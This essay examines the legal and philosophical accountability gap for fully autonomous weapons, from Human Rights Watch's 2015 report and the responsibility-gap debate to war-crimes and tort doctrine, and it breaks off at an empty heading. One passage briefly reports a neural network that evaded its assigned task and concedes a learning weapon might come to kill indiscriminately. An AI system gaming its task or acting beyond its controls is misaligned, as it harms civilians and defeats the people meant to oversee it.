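# The accountability gap for fully autonomous weapons

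## The 2015 report and the moral argument behind it

The accountability gap is the claim that, under existing law, no person or company would be answerable for most of the unlawful harm that fully autonomous weapons might do. In this debate, a fully autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, which requires a person who understands the attack and has real influence over it. In 2004, philosophers began to worry that nobody could fairly answer for what a learning machine does. In 2015, a human rights organisation turned a version of that worry into a legal case for banning the weapons.

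Human Rights Watch made that case in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a 38-page report published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, was a researcher in the organisation's arms division and also taught at the clinic. Human Rights Watch (2015) announced the report in a press release days before diplomats met in Geneva, from 13 to 17 April, to discuss fully autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty. The organisation also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 50 groups that wanted a ban, so the report is advocacy as well as legal analysis.

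*Mind the Gap: The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots* argues that when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers behind it would in most cases escape both criminal and civil liability. It therefore calls on states to prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons, by treaty and in national law. Its thesis is narrower than its subtitle suggests, because it allows that some people and companies could be held liable. A commander who deployed the weapon meaning to commit a crime could be guilty of that crime, and a company that designed one specifically to kill civilians would probably face criminal responsibility too. Human Rights Watch also grants that lawyers could assign responsibility to the state using the weapon "relatively easily".

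### Which weapons, and which law

Robotic weapons fall into three groups according to the human's role. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch counts every out-of-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Including the second group is sensible, since someone with half a second to veto a strike controls very little. But the definition also makes it easier to argue that there is an accountability gap, because it excludes weapons whose strikes a commander can really review and veto, and those are the cases in which blame would be easiest to place.

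In 2015 the organisation wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It listed as precursors defensive systems like Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which respond automatically to incoming munitions. Weapons that fire without a further human command are certainly in use in 2026. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, describes Phalanx in its automatic mode as firing on every object whose size, distance, speed and manoeuvring fall within set ranges. It is harder to establish whether any weapon now in service also lacks *meaningful* human control, because that depends on what the commander knew and could do, which outsiders seldom learn.

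The standard for an unlawful killing comes mainly from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians outweighs the military advantage the attacker anticipates, and the usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have done. A civilian death is therefore not always evidence of a violation. Human Rights Watch doubts that machines could read human intentions well enough for distinction or exercise the judgment that proportionality requires, and it expects violations. The accountability argument does not require this prediction, because even a rare unlawful killing raises the question of who is accountable for it, but the practical importance of the gap depends on how often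 violations occur.

### What counts as accountability

People conflate at least four kinds of responsibility when they discuss who is "responsible" for a death in war. Moral responsibility makes it appropriate to blame a person. Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment, and normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. Civil liability obliges a person or company to pay for harm, sometimes even when they were not at fault. State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for and repair its own wrongful acts, whether or not any individual is guilty. One kind can easily exist without another. For example, a drug company may owe money to a patient it has not wronged, and a state may owe reparation for an air strike although none of its pilots deserves prison.

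Human Rights Watch wants people and companies to be held personally accountable, under criminal or civil law, for two reasons. The first is deterrence. Punishment discourages the offender and others who see it, and works best when the consequences are certain and known beforehand. The second is retribution, in a sense that goes beyond revenge. Condemning the offender shows victims that their rights mattered, and naming a guilty individual spares a whole people collective blame, which can lead to more violence. Human Rights Watch also points to IHL, which obliges states to prosecute grave breaches (the most serious war crimes), and to human rights law, which gives victims a right to a remedy.

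On this view, compensation has value, but it is "not a substitute for deterrence and retribution". A no-fault fund, like those that compensate people injured by vaccines, would pay bereaved families on proof of harm alone. Because the families would not have to show that anyone was at fault, no one would be condemned for the deaths.

Much of the thesis depends on this choice of aims. If accountability means deterrence and retribution, no sum of money can close the gap. Someone who thinks that victims chiefly need payment, and future victims safer weapons, will find the gap much smaller. Leaving states out is also a little awkward, because the organisation itself observes that state responsibility may change a country's conduct, which is surely a kind of deterrence. But holding a state responsible cannot provide a guilty individual to punish, so the argument rests mostly on retribution.

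### Matthias: no prediction, no control

Andreas Matthias set out the moral worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004) as one about machines in general. His examples are elevators, a Mars rover and a robot dog, and he mentions missiles only in passing. He argues that it is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she controls, and that to control something she must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his own house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because candles are not supposed to explode. Control over a machine therefore depends on being able to predict what it will do.

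Learning machines take prediction away, and they do it by degrees. A programmer who writes conventional code can inspect every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights, so its maker can only feed it test cases and watch what comes out. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, goes further still when the learning continues in service, because errors are then part of how the system works and its makers have to permit them. Suppose an adaptive elevator strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither have predicted this nor prevented it, and nobody else could either. No one had enough control to answer for the loss, and that is what Matthias calls the responsibility gap. (A weapon whose software engineers froze after testing would escape the problem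 of learning in service, though not the problem of inspection.)

Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from "unpredictable" to "uncontrolled". He admits in a footnote that engineers can predict such machines statistically, but replies that statistics cannot rule out a particular error. That is true, but people routinely answer for risks they knew only as odds. A driver who speeds through a village and hits a child is responsible, even though he could not have known which child would step into the road. Matthias also accepts that blameless harm is sometimes tolerable. When a remotely driven rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. He concludes that morality and law should adapt to learning machines, not that the machines should be banned, because he thinks modern life cannot do without them.

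Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together on purpose, which makes it hard to say what exactly is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, pull the problem apart:

- A *culpability gap* opens when everyone involved in a wrong has a legitimate excuse, so that nobody deserves blame.
- A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did, for instance because they relied on an opaque system.
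- A *public accountability gap* is the same failure in officials who owe citizens an explanation.
- An *active responsibility gap* opens beforehand, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Soldiers who know the law but have too little training on a new AI weapon, or cannot resist pressure from above, are an example.

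Matthias's gap is one of culpability. Despite its name, the accountability gap in the 2015 report is mostly about culpability too, since it concerns legal guilt, though the report also includes the failure of civil suits. Human Rights Watch would not be satisfied if an officer fully explained a massacre and then walked free. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the problem is older than learning machines, since bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harm for which no individual was clearly to blame.

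### Sparrow's argument, premise by premise

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this worry to war and drew the conclusion Matthias had avoided, that such machines should not be used. His central case is an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are plainly trying to surrender. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who acted on those reasons would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the weapon does so.

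1. A side fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot justly bear responsibility for what a truly autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. The commanding officer who sent it cannot either.
4. The machine itself cannot.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow is writing about a far more capable machine than Human Rights Watch is. Sparrow's autonomous weapon acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. Weapons that only find their own way to a target raise, for Sparrow, no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each shot would avoid the problem only for a while, because the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links will push armies to drop the requirement. And a pilot who approves a strike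 based on an AI's reading of the sensors is already relying on the machine's judgment.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killings in war as a matter of respect. To kill people when nobody will answer for it is to treat the enemy "like vermin", and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. (In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's scheme, the demand for reasons belongs to moral accountability, while the rest of the argument concerns culpability.) The requirement also has a practical basis, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit. It allows for accidents and rules out only weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. Sparrow suggests that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

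Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that it may be fair to blame nobody for some killings. They compare military robots to bridges. An engineer must build a bridge to a certain standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level, and an official must check the work. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere, the deaths are nobody's fault. They would treat military robots in the same way. Regulators set the tolerance level, engineers build to it, commanders stay within the permitted conditions of use, and whoever fails in one of these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. Some failures will still occur when everyone has met these duties, and nobody is to blame for those.

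Simpson and Müller use arithmetic, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, to explain why civilians on the other side should accept the risk that remains when robots fight. Suppose each of 20 million people runs a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. A policy that cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them, but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the last million, brings expected deaths down to 11 (one in the large group and ten in the small one). It is still objectionable, because it puts a million people in more danger for the benefit of the rest. Robots that spare one side's soldiers would be objectionable in the same way if they put the other side's civilians in more danger than human soldiers already do. If robots lower that danger, the better comparison is a policy that removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million.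 Ten people are still likely to die, and the benefit is unequal, but no one is worse off than before.

The argument requires that the robots endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the danger be as low as the technology allows. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu, argues similarly that a commander who turns down a more precise and rigorously constrained AI option, and so accepts avoidable harm, does not stay blameless by abstaining. Both arguments depend on the machines being safer for civilians. Simpson and Müller themselves call whether robots would be safer a deep and difficult question, though they think greater safety is feasible in places where civilians rarely go, or against armoured vehicles with a distinctive shape and heat signature.

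Critics have raised two other objections to Simpson and Müller. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the difficulty with AI is to say what reasonable care consists in, so appealing to a tolerance level comes close to assuming the answer. The essayist in The Gradient imagines a battalion of human soldiers so well trained that it meets both conditions. If one of them murders a prisoner, the battalion's good safety record does not settle whether that soldier deserves punishment. This is a fair objection to using the bridge model for Sparrow's deliberating machine, but a much weaker one for the kind of weapon Human Rights Watch describes, which has no intentions. For such weapons the two sides are closer than they look, since Sparrow tolerates accidents and Simpson and Müller excuse only failures that remain after everyone has taken due care. They disagree about whether blameless killings would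 be the exception or the rule.

One premise of Sparrow's argument is that the designers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, he argues, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. And if the weapon learns and chooses for itself, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The critics mostly do not challenge this premise, although Simpson and Müller's scheme sets a defined standard that engineers can fail to meet.

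Sparrow argues that the officer who orders the use of a fully autonomous weapon is not responsible for what it does. Holding the officer responsible would treat the weapon like artillery, where whoever orders the barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison becomes less apt as autonomy grows. An officer's orders influence a machine that chooses its own targets but do not determine what it does, so punishing the officer means punishing someone for decisions he or she did not make. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier. A child can decide and act, so the adults in command do not fully control what the child does, yet the child does not understand enough to be a fit subject of punishment. Sparrow expects military robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

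Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the example. Joseph Kony and his lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone known to lack the competence for it is negligent, as it would be to let a learner driver take a car out alone. Simpson and Müller accept that a child can sometimes kill with no one fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England, and their parents presumably could not have foreseen it. But those parents had not armed the boys and sent them out to fight. Simpson and Müller seem right about the child soldiers, but their reply applies only where someone was negligent. If a weapon had passed every reasonable test before it bombed the surrendering column, the officer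 looks less like Kony and more like the parents, and the case again depends on the tolerance level.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept what Sparrow says about programmers and machines, and agree that it would be unfair simply to assign the blame to an officer. What they propose is that someone take it on voluntarily. A president or general would sign a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, as a condition of holding high office. A ship's captain already accepts something similar for the crew. Consent removes the unfairness, they argue, and nobody would sign without good evidence that the machines behave. If nobody will sign, nobody should deploy them. (They do not endorse the weapons.)

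This arrangement has clear merit as an incentive. It would make a powerful person care about testing before the first shot, which would address the active responsibility gap and serve the deterrence that Human Rights Watch wants. But it may not establish culpability. Champagne and Tonkens admit that only an agreement connects the signatory to the killing, and they compare the mechanism to scapegoating without the arbitrariness. A volunteer who took every precaution has agreed to be punished but does not necessarily deserve it, and relatives who wanted a guilty party might feel that they had been given a substitute.

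Sparrow argues that the machine is not responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move other people to pity or remorse. An army can dismantle a robot, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result. If engineers did build a robot that could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would have no moral benefit.

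The essay in The Gradient argues that suffering is not necessary. A robot able to work among people would have to learn from criticism, so it would need what the essay calls machine guilt, a state that registers a wrong act and how serious it was, and makes the robot change how it weighs such acts in future. Blame exists partly to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot that can do wrong, take in the criticism and report that it is changing would therefore deserve blame. Disabling it in a way that expressed condemnation could then teach it, and perhaps deter others, even if something that does not hurt is not strictly "punishment". People may be more willing to blame robots than philosophers assume. In one experiment, a robot called Robovie wrongly told players that they had lost a game, and 65 percent of them held it accountable to some degree, although the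 experimenters were secretly operating it.

That last detail could support either side, since it shows people blaming a machine that had decided nothing. The essay also grants that designers could skip the punishment and have the robot correct itself as soon as someone told it of the wrong. That would make the next attack less likely, which is worthwhile, but it looks more like repair than retribution. Human Rights Watch agrees with Sparrow, citing *Killer Robots*, that a robot can neither learn from punishment nor understand that it is being punished, so a verdict against it would give victims nothing.

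## Criminal responsibility of the machine, the operator and the commander

In an ordinary war crime, the same person commits the prohibited act (the *actus reus*) and has the guilty state of mind (the *mens rea*). With a fully autonomous weapon, the machine does the killing, but only the humans behind it have states of mind. Human Rights Watch bases its argument about criminal responsibility on this separation. It considers the machine first, then the people who deployed or built it, and finally the commander as a superior who failed to stop a subordinate.

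### The machine

A fully autonomous weapon could attack civilians, kill a combatant who has surrendered or launch a disproportionate attack, all of which are war crimes under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not do these things with intent, because it is not a moral agent. International tribunals also generally try only "natural persons", meaning human beings. Punishing a machine would achieve nothing, as Sparrow also argued.

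In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, McDougall (2019) reviewed the literature and found general agreement, with a few dissenters, that a weapon cannot be held to account. States at the UN talks agreed in 2018 that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A treaty could give courts jurisdiction over autonomous weapons, but the weapons would still lack intent.

### The person who sends it

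Direct responsibility covers people who commit, plan or order a crime. Human Rights Watch holds that a person would be directly responsible for a robot's act only if that person meant to commit a crime by deploying it, for instance to kill civilians. Otherwise, the commander would have neither ordered nor foreseen the particular attack. Human Rights Watch discusses programmers and manufacturers mainly in a footnote, where it applies the same analysis to them. Responsibility would also be hard to prove, because the operator and the programmers (often a large team) could blame each other.

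Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He argues that a human can still be responsible for an engagement that no human controls, because people decided how to program the weapon and where to use it. According to Schmitt, an operator who uses a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants in an area where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does any commander who ordered it.

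In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Dunlap (2016) argues against *Mind the Gap* that no law can "guarantee" accountability, but that the existing tools are sufficient. In a passage that McDougall quotes, he says that deploying a weapon one expects to attack "unforeseeably" is itself a punishable breach of a commander's duties. Timothy McFarland, whom she also quotes, argues that if nobody can take the precautions needed to ensure that a weapon strikes only legal targets, using it is already illegal, and that anyone who does take them is exercising control, so there is no gap.

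The dilemma leaves out a case that McDougall describes, in which a weapon passes its legal review and extensive testing, its operators use it as intended, and it then kills civilians through behaviour that nobody predicted or had time to stop. She thinks its use could still have been lawful, since the law does not require perfection and no software test is exhaustive. Machines do circumvent their instructions. Researchers at Stanford and Google trained a neural network to turn aerial images into street maps and back, and it developed ways to avoid the task. Schmitt once dismissed robots that "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention, but he later wrote that an expert could not absolutely rule out a learning system coming to kill people indiscriminately. McDougall is right that the gap exists, but her case covers far fewer than "most" unlawful killings by such weapons, unless careful testing regularly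 fails to reveal how they will behave.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replies to sixteen contentions by critics, including Schmitt's. Its section on accountability mostly repeats the 2015 argument. The section's heading overstates that argument by referring to "insurmountable" obstacles to holding "anyone" responsible, whereas the text below it says "in most cases". The better reply to Schmitt is in the discussion of proportionality, which argues that a decision to deploy a weapon is not a decision to attack, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on conditions when the weapon strikes. When deploying the weapon, a commander has only the manufacturer's predictions to rely on. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that roams through a city for days, but much less so for one released over a known trench line for ten minutes, because the two decisions then nearly coincide.

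### Intent, knowledge and risk

Dunlap and McFarland show that careless deployment would be unlawful, but not every unlawful act in war is a crime for which an international court can convict. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule applies. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's trial judges interpreted this awareness as "virtual certainty" that the consequence will follow. Recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough, and neither is *dolus eventualis*, a similar civil-law concept in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes this threshold as increasingly misaligned with autonomous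 military operations.

Even so, Article 30 covers some people who did not want the crime to happen. McDougall thinks there is a good chance of convicting an officer of wilful killing or murder if the officer sends a weapon into a crowded area knowing that it cannot reliably tell who is taking part in the fighting. That officer knew the facts that gave the victims protection. The same goes for someone who keeps using a system after a programming error has become apparent. The separate crime of attacking civilians is harder to prove, since the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Much of the conduct in Schmitt's example can therefore still be prosecuted under the ICC statute, though perhaps under another charge.

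The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a UN court created in 1993, applied a lower standard when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. As Case Matrix Network records, the trial judges required proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. Where there was doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant. The judges were interpreting Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians and punishes "wilful" attacks on them. The Red Cross commentary on that treaty, which *War Torts* quotes, counts recklessness as wilful but not ordinary negligence, though failing to seek precise information may still deserve disciplinary punishment. It is not clear how far other courts would follow the tribunal. *Recklessness,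 Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) examines the claim that recklessness suffices for war crimes, including in the tribunal's targeting cases, and treats the question as unsettled.

Marta Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues that if the ICC accepted recklessness, the law would better cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-powered attack. But she concludes that a gap would remain, because even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where humans and machines work together. Automation changes what the humans know when they act. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and an officer who trusts what the screen shows may not be aware of one.

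*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) illustrates how cursory human review can become by quoting a press report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individuals as targets. According to the report, its users spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the target was male. Lavender is not a fully autonomous weapon, since a person approves each strike. Bo's pessimism about recklessness seems too strong for a reviewer like this, because he surely knows that he has barely checked, even though he may not know which target is wrong.

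An operator may also see an attack going wrong and do nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, which describes further work by Bo, gives the example of a weapon set to attack a tank that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Whether it is a crime not to press the stop button depends on how the law defines the offence. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can apparently commit a crime by omission only where the crime requires a result. Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so it fits the idle operator fairly well. The ICC's crimes of unlawful attack fit badly because they punish the conduct of directing or launching the attack. In many cases, the machine would have fired before the operator could press the button.

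Programmers are harder to convict than commanders, a difference the 2015 footnote obscures. A programmer who deliberately coded a weapon to attack civilians could be guilty of committing the crime through an innocent commander, or jointly with soldiers who shared the plan. A merely careless programmer would be hard to convict, even of aiding the crime. McDougall reports two obstacles identified by McFarland and Tim McCormack. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually finish their work before the conflict begins. The prosecutor would also have to show that the programmer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. McDougall adds that an accessory needs a principal offender, and here there is none.

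### The commander as a superior

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control, if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes. Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as a subordinate and finds four obstacles to applying this doctrine.

The first obstacle alone would rule out command responsibility. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, with all its elements, and a robot has no *mens rea*. Human Rights Watch therefore says that the doctrine would "never be available", and considers the other obstacles only in case a court overlooked this one.

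The second is knowledge. Commanders would know of an attack in advance only if the weapon reported its choice of target before firing. If they also had time to review and veto that choice, the weapon would no longer count as fully autonomous. The more realistic question is whether they had reason to know. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, they must have had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and they are not liable for negligently failing to obtain it. Human Rights Watch asks, without answering, whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model or only about that one. A prosecutor might find this easier to answer for machines than for people, because robots running the same software are likely to share a fault, while one soldier's crime is weak evidence about another soldier. The gap is widest before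 the first known error, when neither the robot nor the commander could be guilty however many people the robot killed.

Article 28 of the ICC statute is stricter with military commanders because it also covers those who, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", a standard that McDougall equates with negligence. The 2015 report uses "should have known" in its summary, but its detailed analysis rests on the tribunal's narrower test. If a commander never asked to see the test results, the tribunal would require proof that he had received alarming information, while the ICC could ask why he had not inquired. Neither standard covers a commander who inquired properly and had good grounds to think the weapon would operate within the law.

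The remaining obstacles, effective control and the duty to prevent or punish, overlap heavily. The tribunal's test for control was whether the superior had the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, and rank alone did not prove that ability. Nobody can punish a robot. It may also act too fast for anyone to stop it, or keep operating after it loses its communications link, an ability armies may regard as an advantage. The commander could have declined to deploy it, but Human Rights Watch thinks it unreasonable to expect that when no crime was foreseeable. The ICC has also been lenient about a commander's distance from the crimes. In 2018 its appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, and McDougall attributes the acquittal at least partly to the judges' deference to his position as a remote commander.

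One objection is that command responsibility is the wrong doctrine because a weapon is not a subordinate. McDougall points out that the doctrine rests on a relationship between people, and that if a commander has done something seriously wrong, a prosecutor can probably charge him as a perpetrator instead. The 2015 report anticipates this objection and argues that calling the robot a weapon changes little, since its operator is still unlikely to have foreseen the deaths.

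That answer works only for deaths that were unforeseeable. If the robot is a weapon, the trial focuses on the decision to release it, and test results, earlier errors and the presence of civilians are all evidence about what the commander knew. The doctrine also still applies between humans. As Schmitt notes, a superior is liable if he knew or should have known that a subordinate had programmed the weapon to commit war crimes, and did nothing. The first obstacle does not arise in that case, because the subordinate has a guilty mind.

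### The surrendering soldiers

The standards diverge in a hypothetical case where a commander releases a munition over a valley to search for enemy infantry and attack them, and nobody can recall it. Twenty minutes later it finds and kills an entire platoon that has laid down its rifles and raised its hands. The charge would be killing soldiers who had surrendered, so the Galić test, which concerned civilians, applies only by analogy.

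| The commander's state of mind | ICC statute | Yugoslavia tribunal's case law | National military law | Would a human soldier in the munition's place close a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the deaths | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | No gap to close |
| Knew they would happen | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty | No gap to close |
| Knew of an unjustified risk | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Varies; manslaughter or a lesser offence is possible | Yes, if the soldier recognised the surrender |
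| Had no reason to foresee them | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Yes, if the soldier recognised the surrender |

In the first variant, the commander has heard that the platoon will surrender, and he chooses this munition because it cannot recognise a surrender. In the second, he does not want to kill them, but he knows when they will surrender and that the munition will attack them anyway. This probably meets the ICC's standard of virtual certainty, though his lawyers would look for any chance that the munition might have missed.

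In the third variant, tests have shown that the munition sometimes fails to recognize a surrender, some of the enemy are known to be wavering, and the commander has a remotely piloted drone available but does not bother to use it. He is reckless, which is not enough to convict him under Article 30 of the ICC statute. His own country might still convict him. American military law, for example, punishes neglect of duty and manslaughter by culpable negligence. The gap is therefore mainly in the ICC statute, and an army that wanted to punish him would often have the means.

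In the fourth variant, the munition had passed every reasonable test and nobody had any sign of a surrender, so the commander is rightly held innocent everywhere.

A human soldier who saw the raised hands and fired anyway would be guilty whatever his commander knew, which is the strongest point in the report's favour. But a soldier who fired because smoke or fear made him misread the scene would also go free, since an honest mistake of fact can negate the mental element of the crime. Replacing the munition with a soldier therefore closes the gap only for deliberate killings. Even when soldiers do the firing, an international prosecutor can find it hard to convict anyone for a mistaken attack, including a very bad one.

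*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) bases its objection on this comparison. Heller argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons should trouble us only if it is larger than the one that already exists when states use only human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets. Bo replies that nobody can make the comparison properly, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and most attacks will mix human and machine decisions. She also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. The word "mistake" can conceal failures all along the chain, as the analyst blames the commander and the commander blames the intelligence. Heller's standard of comparison is the right one, but his expectation about accuracy is still unproven. Even if machines do make fewer mistakes, they could leave more killings unpunished if human soldiers'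 killings are often deliberate.

Bo reported in May 2025 that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes involving autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems, and none of the later work discussed here describes one. The results in the table are therefore predictions. Legal interest in the subject continues, and in March 2026 the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* opened a series on human oversight and accountability.

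### Changing the criminal law instead

States could also respond to a gap by redefining the crimes. Neha Jain, whose proposal McDougall discusses, would punish a commander who authorises a deployment and should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care. Geoffrey Corn would place responsibility higher up, on the officials who buy and field the weapon. In the third variant, a court could convict the commander under Jain's rule, or the officials who fielded the munition under Corn's, if its faults were a foreseeable failure of their review. Both rules would encourage better testing, but neither would cover the fourth variant, where everybody took proper care. Hin-Yan Liu would cover it by making it a crime to bring such weapons onto the battlefield at all, which McDougall observes is effectively a ban.

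McDougall concludes that the accountability gap cannot settle whether to ban fully autonomous weapons. States normally prohibit conduct first and attach criminal penalties afterwards, and every weapons crime in the Rome Statute rests on an earlier prohibition. She says that banning anything that might cause unlawful deaths without a culprit would lead to banning human soldiers too. If states insist that someone be held criminally responsible, they can amend the law. That solution works for recklessness, where an amendment would punish people who deserve it, but not for deaths where nobody is to blame. Convicting someone for those deaths would not achieve retribution, which requires a guilty person.

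## Civil liability and the responsibility of states

A victim's family can sue even when nobody has committed a crime. Civil liability is easier to establish than criminal liability, since it often requires only carelessness and sometimes only a defective product. Human Rights Watch argues, almost entirely from US law, that these suits would also fail. Lawyers often describe American courts as the most favorable to claimants, so a suit that fails there will probably fail elsewhere. The United States is also a leading developer of the technology.

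The first of those reasons is weaker than it looks, because a legal system that compensates people hurt by cars generously can still bar claims from people hurt by its army. The conclusion does seem to hold for governments, though. Canadian courts will not hear suits over the government's policy decisions. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, upheld Germany's immunity from civil suits in Italy, even for serious violations of international law. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), an Oxford book that argues civilians should be able to sue, describes states as having "near blanket immunity" for what they do in war. Britain is a partial exception. In 2013 its Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, but kept the immunity for high-level policy and for decisions made in the heat of battle. A claim that a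 weapon was carelessly tested might fall outside both categories, but extending the ruling from British soldiers' families to those of foreign civilians would be a large step.

### Suing the government

A bereaved family would need money, lawyers, technical experts and years of patience to sue, usually in a distant country. A charity might help, but the government being sued would probably reply that the technology was a state secret.

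Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but three of its exceptions cover most of what an army does with a weapon. The discretionary function exception protects choices that carry out government policy, which probably include choosing a weapon's design and deciding where to use it. The combatant activities exception protects what the armed forces do in wartime. The foreign country exception excludes claims that arise abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States. This last exception defeated a claim over an engineer who died in a take-off crash at an American airbase in Canada. Suing the individual soldier would usually fail too, because another statute protects government employees from most personal suits.

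The Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992) shows how these rules work. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently, and the companies that made Aegis for designing it badly.

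A federal appeals court rejected the government's argument that courts may not review such operations, but the suit against the United States still failed under the combatant activities exception. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court read the exception's "time of war" to include any organised series of hostile encounters on a significant scale. It did not matter whether the crew had been careful or whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb".

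According to the Ninth Circuit, Congress did not want sailors to hesitate in combat for fear of a lawsuit. The court also reasoned that it would make little sense to compensate the few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many people, and that few Americans would want to punish their own servicemen. This comes close to rejecting both deterrence and retribution as aims. The concern about hesitation fits autonomous weapons badly, because a machine does not worry about lawsuits, and the people whom liability might make more careful are engineers and procurement officials, who mostly work far from any battle. But the exception as Congress wrote it would still apply.

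Autonomy did not cause the families' defeat. Aegis was running in a semi-autonomous mode, as Rebecca Crootof notes in *War Torts*, and the crew authorised it to fire. The families would also have lost if a sailor had aimed a gun by eye. Human Rights Watch could answer that with an ordinary weapon there is at least a person to prosecute when the civil suit fails. That is true in principle, though the navy never publicly punished anyone for Flight 655.

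### Suing the manufacturer

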